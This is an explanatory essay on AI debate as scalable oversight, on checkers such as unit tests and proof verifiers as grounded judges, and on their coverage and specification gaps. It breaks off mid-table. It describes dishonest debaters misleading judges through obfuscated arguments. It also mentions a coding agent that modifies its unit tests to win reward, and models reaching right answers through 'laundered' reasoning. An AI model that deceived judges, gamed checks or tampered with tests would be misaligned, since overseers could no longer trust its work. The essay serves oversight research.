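# Unit tests, compilers and proof checkers as judges in AI debate

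## What a judge does in AI debate, and what a checker can replace

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing verdicts on an answer, and a judge weaker than either of them decides which is right. The judge can be a person, a language model or an ordinary program. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do, and perhaps could not check, without help. Training usually rewards the debater the judge picks, so over many debates the system learns whatever tends to win.

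A judge that favours long or confident speeches will produce long-winded and confident debaters, whether or not their claims are true. For some questions, a program can do part of the judging. Anyone can rerun a test on code, compile it, or put a formal proof through a verifier, and the result does not depend on how well either side argued. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a precisely stated claim in this way. A grounded judge is one whose verdict follows from a checker's result, not from how persuasive the arguments are.

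### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. Debate is used for training, so a trained system can later answer without debating. Irving recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the idea grew out of Christiano's work on breaking complex questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly.

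The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a statement the judge can assess, without surveying beaches, prices and weather, so the judge doesn't have to rank every destination. A debater who abandons the line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. If both debaters are strong, the line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they avoided.

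Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others, although a result from complexity theory supports it for ideal debaters. They also list reasons to doubt it. People tend to keep their existing beliefs, and a single line of argument may not be enough to change a false one. A debate may depend on concepts the judge doesn't know. It also pursues only one piece of evidence, though sound judgement often requires combining many weak ones.

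Barnes and Christiano found a further difficulty in 2020, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short rebuttal. A checker removes some of these difficulties, since prior opinions don't bias it and long arguments don't confuse it. It helps less against obfuscation, because an honest debater who cannot say which step is false has no specific claim to submit to it.

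### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. According to the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the judge was an image classifier rather than a human. The researchers had trained this small neural network beforehand to name a digit from a few of its pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six non-black pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% of the time when given four.

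Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge, a classifier, had six or four pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. The debater whose digit the classifier scored higher won. When the liar had to name the false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

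Without that advance commitment, the liar won whenever the classifier chose any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Going second also helped the honest debater. In the four-pixel game without commitment, it won 68.4% of the time when the liar went first and 51.0% when it went first itself. All of these figures are still above the classifier's accuracy on random pixels.

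The higher figures come from a stricter test of honesty than they may suggest, because the experimenters played out all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any one of them succeeded. However, the debaters were search programs rather than trained systems, and they chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the classifier. The experiment therefore approximates the best possible play against this particular judge, but doesn't show whether trained debaters would learn to play that way.

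OpenAI's suggested intuition for the result is that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that demonstrate a lie. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the ban on revealing black pixels, which ruled out the easiest way to show that a digit is not an 8, namely pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

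The pixels were true by construction, but with a classifier as the judge, the liar still won on 11.1% of the images in the six-pixel game.

### What a checker takes in and what it returns

A sorting function, code that should put any list of numbers into ascending order, shows how the common checkers differ.

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the response the code should give. The manual for Python's *unittest* framework describes a test case as checking "for a specific response to a particular set of inputs". A test of the sorting function might use 3, 1, 2 as the input and 1, 2, 3 as the expected response. The computer runs the function and reports a pass or a failure, usually showing the function's actual output if it fails. A pass shows that the function handled that one input correctly, while a single failure refutes the claim that it sorts every list,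 as long as the expected response was itself correct.

A compiler checks source code against the rules of the programming language and returns either a translated program that a machine can run or a list of errors with their locations. In many languages these rules cover types, the kinds of value that each function may receive and return. In such a language, a sorting function that declares a list of integers as its result but returns text will not compile, while one that returns the list in the wrong order will. Because the compiler examines the code and not a particular run, its acceptance holds for every input, but only for the properties that the language can express.

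A proof checker takes a claim written in a formal language and a proof of it, and accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules of inference, from the axioms and earlier steps. A debater can supply the proof, so the checker does not need to find it. An accepted proof about the sorting function could cover every possible list, including those no tester would have thought of. Somebody must still write the claim. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs. In one of its settings, a panel of graders must decide whether a model's formal specification states the issue correctly and faithfully, since the prover cannot decide that.

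### Verdict, evidence or answer key

Much of the literature on debate uses tasks described as "verifiable", but the word covers three arrangements that give very different reasons for trust.

In the simplest arrangement, the checker gives the verdict. Irving and colleagues describe an early case, the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert's opening move was good, but can let two experts play to the end and count the score. On this view, AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, is a debate system "with human judge replaced with rules of Go". Eloquence does not affect the verdict, so the debaters can influence it only by making better moves or, for code, by finding better inputs to run.

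A checker can also supply evidence, settling one disputed claim while a judge weighs the rest. How much is left to weigh varies widely. At one extreme, the judge has very little to do, as in counting prime numbers, another example from the 2018 paper. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second group. Two more splits leave her claiming that 15 is prime, and a single test ends the debate. The judge has done four small sums and examined one number, and doubling the range would add only one more round.

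*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol with the same structure for computations that involve chance. In each round, a prover states the probability of the next bit in the record of a computation, and a cross-examiner argues against the prover's overall claim. If the debate aborts over one of these statements, a verifier settles only that statement and awards the debate to whichever side was right about it. Otherwise, the prover wins. The verifier may need to query an oracle, a source of answers it cannot inspect, so it cannot always settle a statement just by running a program.

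More often, a checker can settle only part of the question. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories in front of human judges who could not read the stories. Debaters could include short quotations, which the software certified as verbatim. That check is about as reliable as a check can be, but it shows only that the words occur in the story. The judge still has to decide whether they support the answer and what the debater has left out.

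In the consultancy condition, one expert argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Human consultants quoted more certified text per round than debaters did, but those assigned the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A tool that certifies quotations cannot supply that missing evidence as an opponent can.

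The judge may also ignore the check. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave the debaters a similar tool, which marked each quotation as verified or unverified. They told the language-model judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

In the remaining arrangement, the checker is an answer key. A fallible judge gives the verdict, and the researchers then compare it with the known answer. Michael and colleagues scored human judges this way and reported 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. The digit experiment also used this arrangement, since the researchers knew every label. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses test cases and hidden solutions to puzzles to grade language-model judges.

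The difference is easiest to see in an experiment that contains both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with known answers. In one condition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the reference answer. In the other conditions, a weaker language model gave the reward, with or without a debate, and the researchers used the reference answers only to measure how far the weaker model's verdicts had drifted from the truth. All conditions used the same problems and answer checker, but the checker affected what the model learned only in the RLVR condition.

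Kenton and colleagues withheld the answers to imitate tasks for which no answers exist, and they note that anyone who had such labels would train on them. An answer key makes an experiment measurable, but it also restricts the experiment to questions that have a key. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objects in Quanta Magazine that findings from questions with clear right answers may not carry over to those that call for nuance. High accuracy on verifiable tasks is therefore evidence about the judge, but it does not show that the judge is as reliable as the checker that graded it.

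### How a checker can be wrong

A checker that passes a wrong answer commits a false acceptance, and one that fails a right answer commits a false rejection. Benchmarks of programming usually report the complements. *AetherCode* (2025), a collection of problems from programming competitions, gives the definitions:

- true positive rate = correct solutions that pass ÷ all correct solutions
- true negative rate = incorrect solutions that fail ÷ all incorrect solutions

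The false rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate, and the false acceptance rate is one minus the true negative rate. *AetherCode* reports true positive and true negative rates of 100%, thanks to test cases that combine automatic generation with expert curation. These rates cover only the collected solutions, so the tests could still accept a solution with a new mistake.

False acceptances come mostly from the coverage gap, the cases that a checker never examines. If the sorting function drops repeated numbers, it will still pass any set of tests in which no list contains the same number twice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+* that a program that is correct in principle but far too slow will also pass if every test input is small. More and better tests narrow the gap. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), adding tests and removing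 thinly tested problems cut the estimated rate of false acceptance from 62% to 4%.

False rejections point to faults in the tests. Wang and colleagues examined 1.18 million automatically generated test cases in the older CodeContests collection and found that only 67.1% respected the constraints of their problems. They also ran the tests on real submissions whose correctness was known. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten of the correct programs. Some of these problems allow many valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

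Elasky and colleagues argue that, in training, a false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. That seems right for occasional errors. But if the tests for a problem reject almost every correct program, a model can learn nothing from that problem, and Wang and colleagues consider such problems unusable for training.

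A separate problem, the specification gap, is the difference between what someone told the checker to check and what people wanted. Suppose the written claim about the sorting function is that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this claim, and a proof checker will rightly accept a proof that it does. The proof covers every case, but the author of the claim forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

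A calculation with invented numbers shows how much doubt each of these errors leaves behind. Let p be the share of answers that are right by the written specification, a the share of right answers that the judge or checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Let s be the share of answers meeting the specification that people nevertheless did not want. The chance that an accepted answer is a wanted one is then

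(1 − s) × a × p ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p)).

The table applies this to 1,000 answers. Its rates are invented, except those for *CodeContests-O* (2026), a later set of tests for the same kind of problem. Those tests accept 89.37% of correct programs and reject 90.89% of incorrect ones.

| Who decides | Right answers in 1,000 | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted answers that are right |
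|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (accepts 85% of right, 30% of wrong) | 600 | 510 | 120 | 81.0% |
| Checker (accepts 99% of right, 5% of wrong) | 600 | 594 | 20 | 96.7% |
| The same checker, counting an 8% specification gap as wrong | 600 | 546 | 68 | 89.0% |
| Tests with the measured rates of *CodeContests-O* | 600 | 536 | 36 | 93.6% |
| Checker (accepts 99% of right, 5% of wrong) | 100 | 99 | 45 | 68.8% |

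Replacing the judge with the checker cuts the number of wrong answers accepted from 120 to 20 and the number of right answers rejected from 90 to 6. The specification gap then cancels about half of this improvement. Better tests would not recover it, because even if a checker made no false acceptances or false rejections, 8% of the answers it accepted would still be unwanted.

Whether the judge suffers the same loss depends on what it looks at. A judge that only applies the written specification also drops, from 81% to about 74.5%. A person who reads the answer with its purpose in mind may notice the empty list. If such a judge did reach 81% measured against what people wanted, the checker would lose its advantage once the specification gap exceeded about 16%.

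The last row applies the same checker to harder questions, on which only one answer in ten is right. Nearly a third of the answers it accepts are now wrong, because so few of the answers it checks are right.

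## Deciding which parts of a question a checker can settle

A program can tell whether a sorting function returns its numbers in order. It cannot tell whether a company should replace the function it already uses, though that larger question contains several claims that a program could test. Anyone planning a debate therefore has to go through the question claim by claim. A claim suits a checker if it passes five tests:

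1. Runnable: someone can write the claim in a form that a machine can run. "The function returns an empty list when it receives one" qualifies, and "the function is elegant" does not.
2. Cheap: checking the claim costs less than working out the answer.
3. Repeatable: anyone who reruns the check gets the same result. A test that reads a live website may pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon.
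4. Tamper-proof: the debaters cannot alter the checker or anything it relies on, such as the file of expected outputs.
5. Sufficient: passing implies what people wanted. A specification gap is a failure of this test.

How long an answer takes to check, compared with how long it takes to produce, varies widely from task to task. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Martin Monperrus, who researches software engineering, proposes the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He sees the same problem in academic publishing, where AI systems generate a paper in minutes and reviewers spend hours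 on each submission.

Preparation can make an answer easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and a thorough set of test cases lets people check code without reading it. Somebody still has to solve the problem or write the tests beforehand, so the preparation is most worthwhile when the same check will be used many times. A check doesn't always have to take less work than answering. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, as Wei notes, but a computer does either in an instant. In practice, the organisers of a debate need to be able to run the check whenever the debaters disagree.

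Wei's essay also proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, verification is fast, many solutions can be verified at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and verification ranks solutions by how good they are. A debate doesn't need the ranking, since a judge can use a bare pass or fail. But the list omits tampering, which becomes a serious risk once a checker's verdict decides a debater's reward. Kenton and colleagues warn that a coding agent might exploit a flaw in its environment's configuration to modify the unit tests.

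*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes demanding machine-checked proofs of safety from AI systems. It would let AI write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", which is the rule the fourth test requires. This rule is fairly easy to keep because a proof checker can be short enough for a person to read. The one the paper describes for the Metamath system is 300 lines of Python.

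A language model that grades answers is not a checker in this sense. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will soon come with a checklist on which several language models confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. He expects the practice to spread from mathematicians, who use proof checkers, and programmers, who use unit tests, to other knowledge work. But a language model may judge the same document differently from one run or version to the next. Even if the model were frozen to prevent this, a persuasive author could still get it to tick an item that the document didn't satisfy.

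### Ten subjects compared

The last column of the table names the tests that a claim in each subject is most likely to fail.

| Subject | Checker | What it settles | What stays with judgement | Tests in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement captures what people meant | Sufficient |
| Mathematics with a known final answer | Comparison with an answer key | Whether the final answer is right | Whether the reasoning supports it | Sufficient |
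| Competitive programming | Test cases with time limits | Whether the program handles the tested inputs | Whether the tests cover enough | Sufficient |
| Maintainable software | Compiler, tests, style checker | Whether the code builds, passes its tests and follows fixed rules | Whether other people can understand and change it | Runnable, sufficient |
| Quotation from a text | Text matching | Whether the words occur in the text | What they mean there, and whether they matter | Sufficient |
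| Forecasts | Comparison with the outcome | Whether the event happened | What to believe beforehand | Cheap, sufficient |
| Laboratory science | Rerun of the analysis, repeat of the experiment | Whether the figures follow from the data, and whether the effect recurs | Design, hidden causes, meaning of the result | Cheap, repeatable, sufficient |
| Contracts and law | Rules written as code | Whether recorded facts meet a precise rule | Vague terms, disputed facts, fairness | Runnable, sufficient |
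| Research proposals | Recalculation of budgets and sample sizes, lookup of references | Whether the arithmetic is right and the cited works exist | Whether the idea is sound, new and worth funding | Runnable, sufficient |
| Value judgements | None for the judgement itself | Some factual premises, and contradictions between stated rankings | The judgement | Runnable, sufficient |

Sufficiency is in doubt in every row, even in formal mathematics, where a valid proof may be of a mistaken statement. In competitive programming, the usual problem is a faulty test suite. Both faults can be fixed, because people largely agree on what the statement or the tests should have covered.

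Maintainability is harder for a machine to check. Kenton and colleagues use it to argue that nearly all tasks have some "fuzzy elements", even coding, the standard example of a machine-checkable task. A style checker can reject any function longer than 50 lines, but that rule is only a rough proxy for what the next programmer needs, because someone can satisfy it by cutting one clear function into six obscure ones.

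Whether a program can settle a question about a contract or a law depends largely on the wording. A program can decide whether a customer returned goods within 30 days of delivery, given the two dates. It can't decide whether the customer returned them "within a reasonable time" unless someone first replaces that phrase with a number, which may change what the parties agreed to. Buyers and sellers often choose vague terms on purpose because they can't foresee every case.

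Value judgements are the clearest example of what a checker cannot settle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that debate training had made an AI research assistant safe. It restricts the assistant to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and leaves out any that involve value judgements. In a debate about whether a city should build a tram line, a program could still check the cost estimates and passenger counts, but it could not settle the choice between a quieter street and a shorter journey.

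*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the subjects with checkable rewards as mathematics, code, formal logic, games that end in a win or a loss, and factual questions that a program can answer from a database. It calls passing without being correct the "only failure mode" of such rewards, but Wang and colleagues found that programming tests also reject some correct programs. A database lookup also depends on the entry being right and on the question matching it. For example, the database may hold one date for the start of a war when several are defensible.

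*ReSyn* (2026) trains models on synthetic reasoning tasks, each with its own verifier that returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. This can produce a great many checkable tasks, but the questions are invented to suit the checkers, so it doesn't provide a new checker for a hospital deciding between two treatments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and that human feedback remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

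### Quotations: the words are there, but do they matter?

Text matching fails only the sufficiency test. It passes the other four about as well as any check can: software can run it, it takes very little compute, it gives the same result every time, and the debaters can't tamper with it if the software holds the original text.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues on science fiction stories, each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and by the end of a typical debate between people, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story. The certificate covers only the quoted words, and an unseen sentence right after them might reverse their meaning.

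Suppose the question is whether a captain sabotaged his ship. One debater quotes him saying "I cut the fuel line", and the software confirms that the quotation is in the text. The opponent then quotes the following page, where the captain admits he said this to protect the engineer. Both quotations are genuine but support opposite answers, so the judge has to interpret the scene. If the opponent had missed the second passage, the judge would have reached the wrong answer from a verified quotation.

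That kind of omission was common when judges went wrong. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38% the judge missed the honest debater's clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. Better text matching would have fixed none of these errors. The percentages overlap because a debate could have more than one of these problems, and they are rough because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts.

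The check certifies a quotation even when it repeats one already given. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. It would be easy to add a rule that rejects repeats, but nobody has a comparable rule for relevance.

Some questions also had no settled answer. After each debate, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was, and 10% of the time they called it totally ambiguous or arguable. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even an ideal judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. They had told judges to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so when a question was ambiguous, the judges had to guess what its author had in mind. Resolving the ambiguity in a real user's question would require considering the user's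 situation, values and goals.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right and matches the answer key, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. The key is enough if the teacher only wants to check the value of the fraction, but not if the teacher wants to know whether the pupil can simplify fractions.

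*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes pilot debates about mathematics in which the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. The models often reached correct answers through illogical steps. In case the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems that had appeared only in the last few months, but the models still got right answers from nonsensical steps. The researchers concluded that the models were "laundering reasoning", most obviously Alibaba's Qwen models.

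They give no rates, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. Plain memorisation is unlikely because the problems are recent, but a model might still guess a small whole number after trying a few easy cases, or work the answer out internally in a way that its written steps do not reflect.

Whatever the cause, correct answers reached through bad steps undermine this kind of debate. A critic normally attacks an answer by finding a bad step. But the judge rules only on the final answer, so if bad steps often lead to correct answers, a critic can expose a real error and still deserve to lose. A judge who follows the critic's sound objection will then reject a correct answer, and one who learns to ignore such objections will also ignore them when the answer is wrong.

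Elasky and colleagues propose replacing the answer key with a rubric, a marking scheme that awards credit for particular steps. Each item is a small claim that someone can in principle check, such as that the solution proves a sequence is bounded. A fully formal proof allows stricter checking, but someone first has to translate the problem and the argument into a formal language. A rubric takes less preparation but relies more on the marker's judgment.

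Written policies offer another way to check reasons as well as results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes turning policies that already exist as executable rules into rewards for both the right decision and the right grounds. For example, if a shop allows refunds within 30 days and a customer comes back after 40, a program could require the model to give the 30-day limit as its reason for refusing, and reject a refusal that cited another rule. According to the paper, checkers that look only at results in mathematics and code cannot provide this information about the grounds. The method relies on the policy's writers having already removed the vagueness that makes most legal reasoning difficult.

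### Claims that take years or money to settle

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a country's inflation will be below 3% in December 2028. Once the official figure exists, a program can instantly compare it with 3%. Until then, it can settle only supporting claims. It can check that the past figures a debater cites match the published series, and that the probabilities a debater gives to rival outcomes add up to 100%. It can also catch a debater who gives an event a higher probability of happening by 2027 than by 2028, which is inconsistent. It can't settle how much a new central bank governor should affect the forecast, which remains a matter of judgement.

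Forecasts that state a probability are harder to check, even after the event. If a debater says that something is 70% likely and it doesn't happen, the debater may still have been right. Over 100 independent forecasts made at 70%, about 70 of the events should occur, but chance alone will often move that count by four or five either way. Even 100 forecasts are therefore too few to reliably tell a forecaster whose events happen 70% of the time from one whose events happen 75% of the time.

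Testing a claim in the laboratory is expensive as well as slow. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Published results are easier to split into parts a checker can settle and parts it can't. Anyone with the raw data and the analysis code can easily rerun the statistics, but repeating the experiment takes materials, equipment and skill. If the second laboratory gets a different result, the two sides may argue about whether it followed the same procedure.

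When an experiment costs too much to run for every debate, researchers can run it for a random sample and compare the results with the judge's verdicts to estimate its error rate. They can do the same with forecasts whose dates have passed, provided that the old questions resemble the new ones.

### Splitting one question into claims

A company asks whether it should move its customer records from an old database to a new one. No program can answer that, but the company can divide the question into four claims:

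- Every record survives the move unchanged. A program copies the records and compares the two sets.
- The company's existing software still works. Its test suite runs against the new database.
- The new database is fast enough. A program replays last month's queries and measures whether 99% of them finish within 200 milliseconds.
- The new system will be easier to maintain, by enough to justify the disruption. A judge decides this after a debate.

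Suppose each of the three checks gives the right verdict 98% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four verdicts are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75.

These figures are invented, and varying them shows where the remaining risk lies.

| Arrangement | Chance that nothing is wrong |
|---|---|
| Three claims checked at 98%, one judged at 80% | 75% |
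| All four claims judged at 80% | 41% |
| Three perfect checks, one claim judged at 80% | 80% |
| Three claims checked at 98%, one judged at 90% | 85% |
| As in the top row, with a 10% chance that the split omits something important | 68% |

Moving three claims to checkers provides most of the benefit. After that, perfecting the checkers adds about five percentage points, while halving the judge's error rate adds more than nine, so a company in this position should spend its next hour on the debate about maintenance.

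Whether the errors are independent makes little difference here. Two checks could fail together if, for example, last month's queries and the test suite both lack refunds. But as long as the four reliabilities stay the same, the chance that all the verdicts are right must lie between 74% and 80%. It is 74% (100 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 20) if the errors never coincide, and 80% if they coincide as often as possible. For four claims each judged at 80% reliability, the range is 20% to 80%, so the estimate depends much more on the assumption of independence.

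The 75% is also a cautious estimate of the chance that the decision is right. Suppose the company will move only if all four claims hold. If the copying program correctly reports corrupted records, the company will rightly stay where it is, even if the judge was wrong about maintenance. But a bad split can lead to the wrong decision even when all four verdicts are correct, for example if nobody thought to ask whether the new database's licence allows commercial use.

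A critic can help find the missing claims. In experiments on code and logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic turned a hard overall judgement into a smaller claim that the judge could check. They hope the same will work for research proposals, where a critic might point to a hidden causal assumption or an outside factor that could explain the expected result. This is still a hypothesis, and the claims a critic extracts from a proposal may need a person to assess them even if they are smaller than the original question.

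### How far formal specification reaches

Tegmark and Omohundro are among the most optimistic about how many claims could move from the judge to a checker if people put enough work into stating them formally. They write that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and they want machines to require a proof of safety before they synthesise DNA, fly a drone or run a program on a powerful chip. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) contrasts such proof with proof "in the weak sense of persuading some judge", which is the only sort an ordinary debate provides.

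The plan is to discover the necessary knowledge and algorithms, write a specification, generate code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. Secure hardware would then check the proof before allowing the code to run or the action to go ahead. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with requirements that are easy to write, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to specify.

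Their main argument for proof over other evidence starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This argument works for a computer whose behaviour people have described completely, but it is much weaker for a laboratory. There, a proof may be missing only because the description leaves out whatever prevents the accident, and any proof that does exist is only as reliable as the description it starts from.

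Andrew Dickson makes this last point in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs would not make the program fail, but it did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. By those figures, flawless software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

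Biology is further from a usable description. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 simulated minutes of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. He adds that some harms cannot be defined at all. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people as badly as a fake, so a program that certifies photographs as genuine would leave the same gap as one that certifies quotations.

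Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He finds a substantial difficulty in each gap between the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality. He says a proof about a model of the world has "just moved it around a bit", since someone must now show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats worry them and why.

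In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann defends a family of approaches that check an AI system's outputs against a world model and a safety specification. She replies that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee, as long as everything in it is true. For example, a model can prove that a machine won't overheat by showing that its temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, by modelling each one against the proteins on the cell's surface. This avoids simulating a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it accepts more false rejections in return for fewer false acceptances.

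That answers the demand for a complete simulation, but only for one route to harm. Dickson had already noted that someone could use gene editing to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a proof about viral entry would not cover. A reader commenting on his essay objected that the original proposals included machines that provably cannot synthesise certain known pathogens. This still narrower claim is easier to establish because checking it is much closer to comparing a sequence with a list, though biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

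The two sides disagree about less than their titles suggest. Ammann recommends formal guarantees where the science is solid and the system is not chaotic, as in electrical grids and supply chains, but does not expect them to work for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both see value in verifying software. The two sides still disagree about how many physical systems people can describe soundly, and whether AI will help people do so in time.

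Better proof-finding alone will not resolve that dispute. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, giving partial credit for code that compiled but did not verify. The model quickly learned to earn higher rewards, but according to the paper, this does not establish that it got better at verification. Even complete success would automate only the writing of code and proofs. Dickson grants that AI may help with proofs; his doubts are about the modelling and specification that come before them.

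## Deciding whether a checkable question still needs a debate

An objection to debating checkable questions is that the second AI system would have nothing to do. The first could attach a formal proof to its answer, and a proof checker would accept or reject the proof whether or not anyone argued against it.

A debate adds nothing to a checkable question when the formal statement covers the whole claim and someone can find and check a proof with an acceptable amount of work. If a system claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers 83 × 97 as proof, one multiplication confirms it. Sorting is slightly harder, but it is easy to state formally that a function returns the same numbers in ascending order for every input, and programmers have proved this for many sorting functions.

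Many proofs that are possible in principle take too much computation to produce. Suppose a company pays a data centre to train a neural network and wants to be sure that the data centre ran the training program. Cryptographic proofs of this are short and easy to check, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

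When a proof is unavailable or impractical to produce, an opponent can sometimes expose a false claim without one by finding the one place where the claim fails.

### Claims with too many cases to test

Suppose a debater claims that its function correctly divides any signed 32-bit whole number by any other except zero. There are about 18 billion billion pairs of numbers, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take nearly 600 years. Now suppose the function is wrong only when it divides −2,147,483,648 by −1. The answer should be 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit number. Random tests would almost certainly miss this pair. A critic that knows how computers store numbers could identify it immediately, and running the function once on that pair would refute the claim.

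If the critic finds no failing pair, the claim may still be false. The result is more reassuring if the critic usually finds faults in functions that have them, and researchers can measure how often it does by planting faults. A formal proof that covered every pair would make the critic unnecessary again.

### Halving a disagreement

Two companies run the same 1,048,576-step program for a client and report different results. A client with enough computing power to rerun the program would not have needed the companies. The client can find out who is wrong with much less computation by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, as in the earlier example about counting primes.

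Both companies started from the same input, so they agree on the machine's state (the contents of its memory and registers) before the first step. They disagree on its state after the last step. The client asks each of them for the state at the halfway point, after step 524,288. If the two states match, the companies diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. Either way, the client now has a stretch half as long, with agreement at its start and disagreement at its end, and can ask for the state at its midpoint.

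Twenty questions reduce the dispute to a single step, because 1,048,576 is 2^20. The table shows a case where one company went wrong at step 700,001.

| Question | Compare states after step | Do they match? | Disputed stretch | Steps in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
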